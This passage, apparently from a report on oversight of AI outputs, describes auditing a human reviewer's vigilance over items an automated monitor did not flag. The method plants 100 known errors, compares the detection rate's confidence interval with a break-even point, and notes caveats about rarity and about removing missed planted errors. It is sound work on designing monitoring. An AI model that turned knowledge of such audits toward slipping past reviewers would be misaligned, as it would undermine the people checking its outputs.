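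An organisation can measure a reviewer's vigilance and compare it with the break-even point. For example, it could plant 100 known errors among the outputs the monitor did not flag and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 40, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 50%, safely above the 25% break-even point in the constructed example. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a monitor misses, so a result close to the break-even point should count as a failure. Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which should help the reviewer stay alert if Wolfe is right about rarity, but somebody must remove the planted errors the reviewer overlooks.
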